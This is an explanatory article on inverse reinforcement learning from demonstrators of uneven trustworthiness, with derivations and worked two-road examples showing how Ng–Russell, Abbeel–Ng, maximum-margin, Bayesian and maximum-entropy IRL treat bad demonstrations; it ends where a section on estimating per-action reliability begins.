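# Inverse reinforcement learning from experts of varying trustworthiness, compared with earlier methods

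## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about the experts it learns from?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical description of what someone wants, from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell derived three early IRL algorithms and suggested using them to learn a skill from someone who has it, or to find out what reward a natural system optimises.

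Both uses depend on the recorded behaviour being worth learning from. Most IRL methods treat all of it as equally trustworthy, although real records mix skilled people with beginners, careless people and the occasional cheat. A smaller group of methods drops that assumption. Some estimate how far each person, or even each action, reflects the true reward. Others limit the damage from bad behaviour without such estimates.

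### Decisions, rewards and long-run values

IRL describes behaviour with a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of driving across a city as quickly as possible. The states are the junctions where the car can be, and the actions are the roads leading out of each one. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each possible next junction (a closed road may send the car somewhere unintended). The reward is a number attached to each move, negative here because every road takes time and effort. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives rewards less weight the later they arrive.

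A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The demonstrator is the person or program whose driving is recorded. A trajectory is one recorded trip, stored as a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$.

Sensible drivers do not judge a road by its own length alone, since a quick road may end in a traffic jam. The quantity that matters is the long-run value $Q^*(s,a)$: the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible from then on. It satisfies

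$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An optimal policy always takes an action with the largest $Q^*$. In the forward problem the reward $R$ is known and the policy is missing. In the inverse problem the learner has the trajectories, and usually the transition probabilities and γ as well, and has to find $R$.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

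If every road has a reward of zero, every route is optimal, so that reward fits any driver's choices and gives no information about what the driver prefers. Multiplying all rewards by ten also doesn't change which route is best.

A less obvious case is a city that charges drivers five units for entering the old town and refunds the five when they leave. Ignoring discounting, anyone who starts and finishes outside the old town comes out even whichever way they go, so the charge changes the reward on many roads and the best route on none. The general form of this trick, potential shaping, picks any function Φ of the state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each move. Along an endless trajectory the additions cancel in pairs:

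$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every trajectory from the same starting state shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays put.

More data does not help with any of this. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no number of demonstrations can distinguish two rewards that induce exactly the same expert behaviour. They add that the ambiguity is often harmless, because someone who only wants a good policy for the same city can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

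The feasible reward set contains all rewards consistent with the observed behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale of the rewards by requiring them to be non-negative and to sum to one. The set still includes the flat reward, which is equal everywhere.

The learner needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for what people do given their reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes an IRL algorithm as one that inverts such a model. The simplest model assumes that people act perfectly optimally, but then a single mistake can mislead the learner. Suppose a driver makes the same trip every day and always takes the ring road, except for one day when he goes through the city centre by mistake. Under perfect optimality, the learner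 must conclude that the two routes are exactly equal in value, despite all the trips on the ring road.

### The Boltzmann model

The usual remedy lets people make mistakes but makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In the Boltzmann model the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

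The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how closely choices follow value. Suppose a driver has two options, and the ring road is better than the centre by an amount Δ. The formula then reduces to

$$P(\text{ring road}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}.$$

With rewards in minutes and an advantage of Δ = 2 minutes, the choice runs from a coin toss to near-certainty:

| β | Chance of the ring road | Chance of the centre |
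|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Because the formula depends only on the product βΔ, a careful driver with a mild preference can look identical to a careless driver with a strong one. A learner therefore has to fix the scale of either β or the reward before it can estimate the other.

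The Boltzmann model is used partly for convenience, but it also has some independent support. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites its use in explaining how people bet and how they look at advertisements. The paper also describes a derivation in which the Boltzmann policy is optimal for an agent that starts with no preference among actions and has limited capacity, governed by β, to work out which are rewarding. However, the model can make odd predictions. If two equally good routes each attract half the drivers, and the city paints a line down one road so that it counts as two routes, the model predicts that two thirds of drivers will take that road.

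*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists two behavioural models besides Boltzmann choice. The maximum-entropy model applies the exponential to the return of a whole trajectory, and sparse-noise models assume the expert behaves rationally apart from rare deviations. Some papers also replace $Q^*$ with a "soft" value, which assumes that the agent's later choices are somewhat random too.

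β sets how much the learner trusts the expert's choices. At β = 5, a wrong turn has odds of about one in 22,000 in the table, so a learner that fixes β there will revise its reward to account for a single slip. At β near zero, it learns almost nothing from any choice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) used simulations to test how a wrong β affects the inferred reward. The experiments generated Boltzmann behaviour at various true values of β, then inferred the reward using a fitted β, a default of 1, or the true value. Fitting β improved the inferred rewards, most of all when the simulated person was noisy. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. The paper explains this with a proof that, once a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

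### The equal-trust assumption

Given a set $D$ of trajectories from several demonstrators, a standard learner multiplies the Boltzmann probabilities of everything it saw:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_i \prod_t \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s_{it}, a_{it}; R)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s_{it}, a'; R)\big)},$$

where $i$ counts trajectories and $t$ counts steps. The states and actions carry subscripts. Neither $R$ nor β does, and that is the equal-trust assumption in symbols.

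Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, split the usual assumption about experts into two parts. The first is that all demonstrators optimise the same reward, which the learner is trying to recover. The second is that their actions consistently follow the optimal policy for that reward. A finite β only relaxes the second part. Demonstrators may now err, but they all err at the same rate for a given loss of reward, on every trip and at every junction. Twelve years later, Kim and colleagues still describe a single optimal demonstrator as the typical assumption in the field.

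A small example shows how much error the assumption can cause. Suppose the ring road is better by 2 minutes and competent drivers choose with β = 2, so they take it 98.2% of the time. Suppose also that one trip in ten comes from a driver who always goes through the centre. The pooled share for the ring road is then 88.4%. A learner that applies β = 2 to everyone solves $1/(1+e^{-2\Delta}) = 0.884$ and estimates the ring road's advantage as Δ ≈ 1.0 minute, half the true value. Collecting a million more trips in the same proportions would not correct the estimate.

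### How demonstrators fall short

*Random slips* are the mildest failing. The driver knows the city and has the same goals as everyone else, but chooses with a low β. A learner that uses the right β for that driver can still recover the value differences from enough trips.

Zheng and colleagues use the term *sparse noise* for behaviour that is mostly near-optimal but includes a few gross outliers. The Boltzmann model handles sparse noise poorly because it treats large mistakes as exponentially unlikely. At β = 1, it gives an expert choosing between two roads about a one in 485 million chance of taking the one that is 20 minutes slower. A learner that relies on this model will greatly distort its estimate of the reward to make such a detour look reasonable.

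Some demonstrators follow value closely but have *a biased idea of the reward*. Zheng and colleagues give the example of new taxi drivers who are partly wrong about the cost of each road. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) writes the reward such a person pursues as $r + \varepsilon_i$, the true reward plus a personal deviation. It calls a demonstrator with small ε accurate and one with high β precise. The two qualities are independent. A driver who takes the same inferior road every day is very precise, so a learner that equates consistency with skill will give that driver's demonstrations the most weight.

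*False beliefs about the environment* can produce equally consistent errors in someone whose goals are sound. A driver who thinks a closed bridge is open has the right reward but the wrong transition probabilities. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, formalise several beliefs of this kind. Under the illusion of control, the person's beliefs are the true transition probabilities raised to a power and rescaled, so a large power makes the most likely outcome seem certain. Under optimism, good outcomes seem more likely than they are. They model short-sightedness separately, as a discount factor that is too low or a planning horizon that is too short.

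Lastly, experts may *deliberately misbehave*. Zheng and colleagues give the example of experienced taxi drivers who know the best route but take a longer one to raise the fare. They class this as a departure from the optimal policy by someone who knows the correct reward. The recorded detour is equally consistent with a driver skilfully pursuing a different reward, the fare.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with known biases so that they could compare the inferred rewards with the true ones. Treating a systematically biased person as noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the prior guess about the rewards. Modelling the right type of bias worked better than the noise model, even when the assumed strength of the bias was not exact.

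They also found that biased behaviour can be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour if the learner models the bias correctly. In their motorway example, a far-sighted driver merges the same way whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. A learner should therefore not discard behaviour just because the expert has low trustworthiness.

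### Learning a reward or copying a policy

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy to the recorded state–action pairs, without inferring a reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the difference between cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as one between how an expert solves a task and why the expert acts that way. In the city example of Gammelli and colleagues, a cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular junction, and can fail at junctions the expert never visited. A learned reward might instead favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies anywhere.

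A reward also remains useful when the environment changes, provided that it is accurate. Suppose the city puts a toll on the ring road that drivers mind as much as 1.5 minutes of delay. The ring road is still the better choice because its true advantage is 2 minutes. But the pooled estimate of that advantage is only 1.0 minute, so drivers routed by the learned reward would now take the wrong road, although they would have taken the right one before the toll.

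Untrustworthy demonstrations also harm behavioral cloning, and several methods for weighing demonstrators produce only a policy. Good results from such a method are evidence that it can imitate selectively, but they don't show whether anyone could recover the reward from the same data.

### Measures of accuracy

The most direct measure is reward error, usually the mean squared difference between learned and true rewards across states. Calculating it requires knowing the true reward, which in practice means using a simulation. Reward error also penalises harmless differences. A reward that differs from the truth only by an old-town charge and refund has a large error even though its optimal policies are the same.

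The suboptimality gap measures consequences instead. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π under reward $R$, the gap is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(R,\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi).$$

Researchers can take the policy that is optimal under the learned reward and compute how far it falls short of the best possible policy under the true reward. Kim and colleagues do the reverse, measuring how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the learned reward. Every policy is optimal under a flat reward, so a flat reward always gives a gap of zero on this measure. A small gap is therefore informative only if the method has ruled out flat rewards by other means.

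Papers on video games and simulated robot control mostly report the return of the learned policy, which is its score under the environment's own reward. In their simulated control tasks, Beliaev and Pedarsani divide this return by that of the best demonstrator, so a value above 1 means the learner outperformed every demonstrator. They examined the recovered reward itself only in a small grid world, because they considered rewards hard to interpret in complex environments. A high return shows that the learned behaviour is good in the environment where it was tested, but the recovered reward can still contain large errors, as the toll example shows.

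The true reward is unknown for real people, so Zheng and colleagues, who studied taxi trips in Shenzhen, set some trips aside and computed how likely the drivers' choices in them were under the learned reward. A higher likelihood means better prediction. The value of this test depends on which trips are set aside, and they excluded trips without passengers. If the test set had the same share of bad behaviour as the training data, a learner could score higher by predicting the bad behaviour too.

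Researchers can also test methods that estimate reliability by checking whether bad trajectories get low scores. The standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen good trajectory gets a higher reliability score than a randomly chosen bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The test requires someone to label the bad trajectories first. A method can also get a high AUC with a mediocre learned reward, because even a rough estimate of the reward is enough to spot a 20-minute detour.

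## What do the earlier methods do with untrustworthy behaviour?

As an example, drivers make 100 recorded trips between the same two places, choosing between two roads each time. Drivers who take the better road nine times in ten make 90 of the trips, and drivers who always take the worse road make the other 10. The record therefore holds 81 trips on the better road and 19 on the worse one. With β set to 1, the competent drivers' choices imply a reward gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 between the roads. An ideal learner would recover that gap, and a tolerable one would at least rank the roads correctly. The five main earlier methods differ in how they treat the 10 bad trips.

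### Ng and Russell's optimality constraints

The algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* start from optimal behaviour. Suppose that the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state, and write $a_1$ for the expert's action in every state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for this policy to be optimal. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so only what follows can separate them:

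$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_1)\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the expert's policy. It is linear in the reward, $V^\pi = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, where $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$. Substituting gives a set of linear inequalities in $R$:

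$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0.$$

A flat reward makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward that makes the expert's policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible, within a limit on the size of the rewards. A standard linear-programming solver can do this quickly.

These inequalities do not allow for mistakes in the recorded behaviour. If the only recorded trip through a junction came from a bad driver, the learner must treat the worse road as the best one there, and the objective then makes that road look as much better as possible. Because the matrix $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}$ adds up everything that happens after each state, a wrong action at one junction also changes the constraints at every junction from which a driver might reach it.

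A learner that first took a majority vote at each junction would rank the two roads correctly, 81 to 19. But the limit on the rewards, not the drivers' choices, would determine the size of the gap.

### Abbeel and Ng's feature matching

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an expert who tries to maximise a reward but may not succeed. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = \theta^* \cdot f(s)$, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The learner knows the features and not the weights. The feature expectations of a policy are

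$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t)\Big],$$

and the policy's expected return is simply $\theta^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If a policy's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, $\mu_E$, and the weight vector has length at most 1, then

$$|\theta^*\cdot\mu(\pi) - \theta^*\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|\theta^*\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

(This ε is a tolerance, not a reward bias.) So a learner can match the expert's return without ever finding out the true weights. The algorithm does it in a loop:

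1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no more than ε. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the loop ends, at least one policy on the list does as well as the expert, to within ε, under the true reward. A designer can inspect the list and choose a policy, or the learner can mix the policies to nearly match the expert's feature expectations.

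In the two-road example, let the single feature be 1 on the better road and 0 on the worse one, so that $\mu_E = 0.81$. Suppose the algorithm starts with the policy that always takes the worse road. With a positive weight, the expert scores higher than this policy, and the best policy always takes the better road. The list now contains policies with feature expectations of 0 and 1. The second policy beats the expert for any positive weight, and the first does for any negative weight. The largest margin is therefore zero, at a weight of zero, and the algorithm stops.

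The learned reward is flat. Gammelli and colleagues describe this collapse as a risk whenever the expert is suboptimal, and here the 90 competent trips alone would cause it. If the learner mixes the two policies to match the record, it sends 19% of drivers down the worse road. A designer who inspects the list can do much better by choosing the policy that always takes the better road, but only if they can already recognise a good policy.

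Abbeel and Ng also prove how many recorded trajectories are enough. With $k$ features, the learner comes within ε of the expert with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of trajectories $m$ satisfies

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Those trajectories reduce only sampling error. If a tenth of the trips are bad, the guarantee is relative to the average of good and bad trips, however long the record is. The grid-world experiments in the paper don't test this case, because their demonstrations come from an optimal policy.

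### Maximum-margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted to teach outdoor robots which terrain to avoid by showing them example routes. Their method asks for each example to beat every alternative by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is, but lets the learner violate this requirement at a price. In slightly simplified notation, it solves

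$$\min_{\theta,\zeta}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\zeta_i^{\,q} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\cdot\mu_i + \zeta_i \ge \theta\cdot\mu(\pi) + L_i(\pi) \;\text{ for all } \pi,\, i.$$

Example $i$ has feature counts $\mu_i$. The loss $L_i(\pi)$ measures how far policy $\pi$ departs from that example, for instance by counting the places it visits that the teacher did not. The slack variable $\zeta_i$ is the amount by which the example misses its required margin, and $C$ sets how heavily slack is penalised. The exponent $q$ is 1 or 2. The objective also has a weight $c_i$ for each example, but Ratliff and colleagues use it to correct for differences in length, not in quality.

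Slack prevents the collapse to a flat reward, as Gammelli and colleagues point out. The effect of a bad example then depends on $q$. In the two-road case, let θ be the advantage of the better road, and let the loss be 1 for choosing a different road from the one in the example. A trip on the better road misses its margin by $\max(0, 1-\theta)$, and a trip on the worse road misses it by $\max(0, 1+\theta)$.

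With $q = 1$ and a large $C$, the minimum is at θ = 1 whether or not the record includes the 10 bad trips. The method acts like a majority vote here, which protects well against a minority of bad drivers. With $q = 2$ and a large $C$, the minimum is at the share of trips on the better road minus the share on the worse one, which is 0.80 for the competent drivers alone and 0.62 for the whole record. Squaring penalises large violations disproportionately, so the worst demonstrations influence the reward most. Ratliff and colleagues used $q = 2$ in their experiments.

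Neither number estimates the true gap of 2.20. The scale depends on the designer's choice of loss, and with $q = 1$, a road that 60% of drivers prefer can get the same advantage as one that 99% prefer.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that margin methods suffer when no single reward makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They note that this often happens because the demonstrator is imperfect or the features leave out something the demonstrator cares about. One of Ratliff and colleagues' guarantees limits how fast the learner's total loss can grow, but it assumes that some set of weights meets every margin exactly. Two drivers who choose different roads for the same trip break that assumption, although a weaker guarantee remains.

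### Bayesian IRL with one β

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one:

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid R)\,P(R).$$

The prior $P(R)$ is the learner's distribution over rewards before it observes any data. The likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities from the previous section, with the same β for every action. To sample from the posterior, the original algorithm proposes a reward, solves the planning problem for it, computes how likely the recorded actions are under the resulting values, and accepts or rejects the proposal accordingly. It may have to repeat these steps thousands of times.

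Ramachandran and Amir treat β as a single known number, which Zheng and colleagues identify as an implicit form of the equal-trust assumption. One bad action can then carry a surprising amount of weight. Write $g = \beta\Delta$ for the gap between the roads, and $p$ for the Boltzmann probability of the better one. A trip on the better road adds $\ln p$ to the log-likelihood, which rises with $g$ at the rate $1-p$. A trip on the worse road adds $\ln(1-p)$, which falls at the rate $p$. The ratio of the two rates is

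$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{g}.$$

At the true gap of 2.20, each trip on the worse road cancels nine on the better road. This number grows as the majority becomes more reliable. If competent drivers took the better road 99 times in 100, each trip on the worse road would cancel 99.

With a flat prior, the posterior for the two-road record peaks where the two pulls balance, at ln(81/19) = 1.45. Its standard deviation is about 0.26, so the true gap lies almost three standard deviations above the peak. With 10,000 trips in the same proportions, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.026, and the true gap is 29 standard deviations above the peak. The posterior shows the learner's uncertainty about the reward given the assumed β and equal trust, but not uncertainty about those assumptions. An informative prior can keep the estimate closer to the truth when the record is small, but its influence fades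 as trips accumulate.

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite the log-likelihood in a form that makes the pooling explicit. Dividing by the number of recorded actions gives

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{s,a} \hat\mu_E(s)\,\hat\pi_E(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\hat\mu_E(s)$ is the share of the record spent in state $s$ and $\hat\pi_E(a \mid s)$ is the share of visits to that state in which the demonstrators took action $a$. The identity of the driver has disappeared. The record of 90 competent trips and 10 bad ones gives exactly the same $J$ as a record in which every driver errs 19% of the time, and in the second case 1.45 would be the right answer.

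The Bayesian framework itself does not require a single β. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that using a different model of the expert only requires changing the likelihood, and several later methods do this.

### Deriving maximum-entropy IRL

Like Abbeel and Ng, Ziebart and colleagues require the learner's average features to match the demonstrators'. Many distributions over trajectories meet this requirement. They choose the one with the greatest entropy, the most random one, because any other would imply preferences that the features do not support.

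If every action has a certain outcome, the learner can work directly with the probability $p(\tau)$ of each trajectory. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals along a trajectory and $\hat\mu$ their average over the record. The problem is

$$\max_p\; -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\ln p(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau p(\tau) f(\tau) = \hat\mu, \quad \sum_\tau p(\tau) = 1.$$

Attach a multiplier θ to the first constraint and η to the second, and set the derivative with respect to $p(\tau)$ to zero:

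$$-\ln p(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \eta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

The normalising constant $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}$ over all trajectories. The multipliers are the reward weights, and a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward.

Random outcomes complicate this, since a driver chooses the road but not the traffic. The entropy should then count only the randomness of the choices. Beliaev and Pedarsani use this later version, which maximises the discounted causal entropy

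$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t -\gamma^t \ln\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(\pi) = \hat\mu.$$

With multipliers θ again, the quantity to maximise is $H(\pi) + \theta\cdot(\mu(\pi) - \hat\mu)$. For fixed θ this is an ordinary decision problem in which the agent earns $\theta\cdot f(s,a)$ at each step, plus a bonus of $-\ln\pi(a \mid s)$ for being unpredictable. The best achievable value satisfies

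$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[Q(s,a) - \ln\pi(a \mid s)\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = \theta\cdot f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Setting the derivative for each action to zero, as before, makes $\pi(a \mid s)$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Putting that back into the formula for $V$ gives the soft value recursion:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

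The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smooth substitute for the maximum. For example, two actions worth 5 and 3 have a soft value of 5.13, slightly above the maximum of 5.

It remains to find θ. For each θ, the maximised quantity is

$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big] - \theta\cdot\hat\mu,$$

and the θ that solves the constrained problem minimises it. A small change in θ alters the first term directly, through the rewards, and indirectly, through the policy. The indirect effect vanishes to first order because the policy is already the best one for that θ. The derivative of $\mathbb{E}[V_\theta(s_0)]$ is therefore just $\mu(\pi_\theta)$, and the direction that improves the fit is

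$$-\nabla G(\theta) = \hat\mu - \mu(\pi_\theta),$$

the observed features minus the expected ones. If drivers in the record use motorways more than the current model predicts, the learner raises the reward for motorways. It stops when the two agree.

Minimising $G$ also maximises the likelihood of the record. The logarithm of the policy is $\ln\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \theta\cdot f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$. When this is summed along a trajectory with weights $\gamma^t$, the values cancel in pairs on average, as the potentials do in potential shaping. This leaves $\theta\cdot\hat\mu - \mathbb{E}[V_\theta(s_0)]$, which is $-G(\theta)$. So the most random policy that matches the features is also the policy of this form that best predicts the recorded choices, with later choices discounted.

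The learner repeats two passes. A backward pass from the end of the trip computes the soft values and the policy. A forward pass from the start computes how often that policy visits each state, which gives the expected features. The original 2008 algorithm does this too, but approximates the effect of random outcomes. Its backward pass averages $e^{V(s')}$ where the later version averages $V(s')$, so it overrates actions with uncertain outcomes. An action with even chances of leading to values of 0 and 10 counts as 9.3 instead of 5. The two versions agree on road networks where each turn always leads to the same road.

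### What maximum entropy tolerates

This method copes well with mild, even noise. It gives every trajectory some probability, so an occasional bad turn doesn't make the demonstrations impossible. If all demonstrators follow the soft policy for $\beta\theta^*$ with the same β, the learner recovers $\beta\theta^*$ from enough data. All the weights shrink by the same factor, so the trade-offs between features and the best route stay the same. On the 90 competent trips alone, the estimate is ln(81/9) = ln 9, which is exactly right.

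Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on real driving that was far from perfect. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and learned one reward for all of them, on a map of more than 300,000 road segments. Each method had to predict the route of 7,403 unseen trips from their start and end points:

| Method | Average distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
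|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy has a small advantage over the Boltzmann model. Ziebart and colleagues explain it with a map in which one road leads directly to the destination and another splits into two on the way. If all three routes are equally good, maximum entropy gives each a third of the trips. The Boltzmann model splits the trips evenly at the first junction, so the direct road gets half and the other two routes get a quarter each. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can therefore infer that drivers prefer some routes when the difference in trips comes only from the layout of the map.

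The comparison provides less evidence about bad demonstrations. Before training, Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of the trips for being too short, too cyclic or too noisy. Some of that noise was in the GPS signal, but a taxi that drives in circles to raise the fare would also look cyclic. All the methods in the table were trained and tested only on trips that passed this filter.

### Why the learner ends up average

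The earlier methods run into problems when the noise is uneven. Beliaev and Pedarsani state that maximum-entropy IRL on a pooled record performs exactly as well as the average demonstrator. They don't write out a proof, but the result follows in a few lines from the matching constraint.

Suppose that $N$ demonstrators contribute equal numbers of trajectories, and that demonstrator $i$ follows policy $\pi_i$. With enough data, the pooled features are the average of the demonstrators' feature expectations:

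$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mu(\pi_i).$$

At the solution, the learned policy $\pi_{\text{IRL}}$ satisfies $\mu(\pi_{\text{IRL}}) = \hat\mu$. The true reward is linear in the features, so multiplying both sides by the true weights turns features into returns:

$$J(\pi_{\text{IRL}}) = \theta^*\cdot\mu(\pi_{\text{IRL}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \theta^*\cdot\mu(\pi_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N J(\pi_i).$$

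The learner doesn't need to know $\theta^*$ for this to hold. Demonstrators who contribute more trajectories get more weight in the average. The proof doesn't rely on entropy, so the equality also holds for an Abbeel–Ng mixture that matches the pooled features exactly.

Beliaev and Pedarsani also claim that this average cannot exceed the return of the soft policy for the true weights, but it can for some demonstrators. If one road's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the soft policy takes the better road 73% of the time, while demonstrators with β = 2 take it 88% of the time. The return of the best policy under the true reward is always a valid upper limit.

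In the two-road example, the learned policy takes the better road 81% of the time, and the estimated gap is ln(81/19) = 1.45 instead of 2.20. Ten bad trips in a hundred have removed a third of the gap. The loss grows steadily with their share:

| Share of trips by drivers who always take the worse road | Pooled share on the better road | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 2.20 |
| 1% | 89.1% | 2.10 |
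| 5% | 85.5% | 1.77 |
| 10% | 81.0% | 1.45 |
| 20% | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| 30% | 63.0% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 45.0% | −0.20 |

This happens even when most drivers are excellent. If those drivers took the better road 99 times in 100, the true gap would be 4.60, but adding 10% bad trips would lower the estimate to 2.10.

The averaging result applies to the soft policy. A user can instead compute the best policy for the learned reward, which always takes the better road as long as the estimated gap is positive. In this example, the gap stays positive until bad drivers make up 44% of the record. This fix works well here, where there are only two roads and one decision.

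With more options, the ranking can fail much sooner. Suppose there are three roads, and the second and third are worse than the first by 1 and 5. Competent drivers with β = 1 take them 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5% of the time. Now let a quarter of the trips come from drivers who always take the third road. The pooled shares become 54.6%, 20.1% and 25.4%. A learner with a separate weight for each road then ranks the third road above the second, but it still ranks the first highest, so the error would go unnoticed until the first road closed.

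Beliaev and Pedarsani saw a similar distortion in a simulated grid world with reward in three corners. Their flawed demonstrators went to the top-left corner too often, and maximum-entropy IRL gave that corner too much reward. Their own method, IRLEED, changes the gradient so that each demonstrator has a separate β and reward bias.

Their control tasks show that the equality does not hold for every later version of the method. They tested inverse soft-Q learning, which uses a neural network and learns the reward and the policy together. In a pole-balancing task with imprecise and inaccurate demonstrators, the average demonstrator achieved 58% of the best demonstrator's score, while the learner achieved 97%. In a moon-landing task, the figures were 46% and 68%. The proof requires linear features and exact matching, neither of which is guaranteed when a neural network is trained on limited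 data.

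## How can a learner estimate the reliability of each action?

A learner that pools all demonstrations ends up average because it gives bad ones as much weight as good ones. It could give the bad ones less weight, but it would first need to know which ones are bad. Zheng and colleagues found only a few earlier methods for imperfect demonstrations, and object that those methods get the quality of each demonstration from an outside source. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) report in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that one of these methods, by Grollman and Billard, requires a person to label the demonstrations as failures and then sort them by hand into those that overshoot the goal and those that undershoot it.

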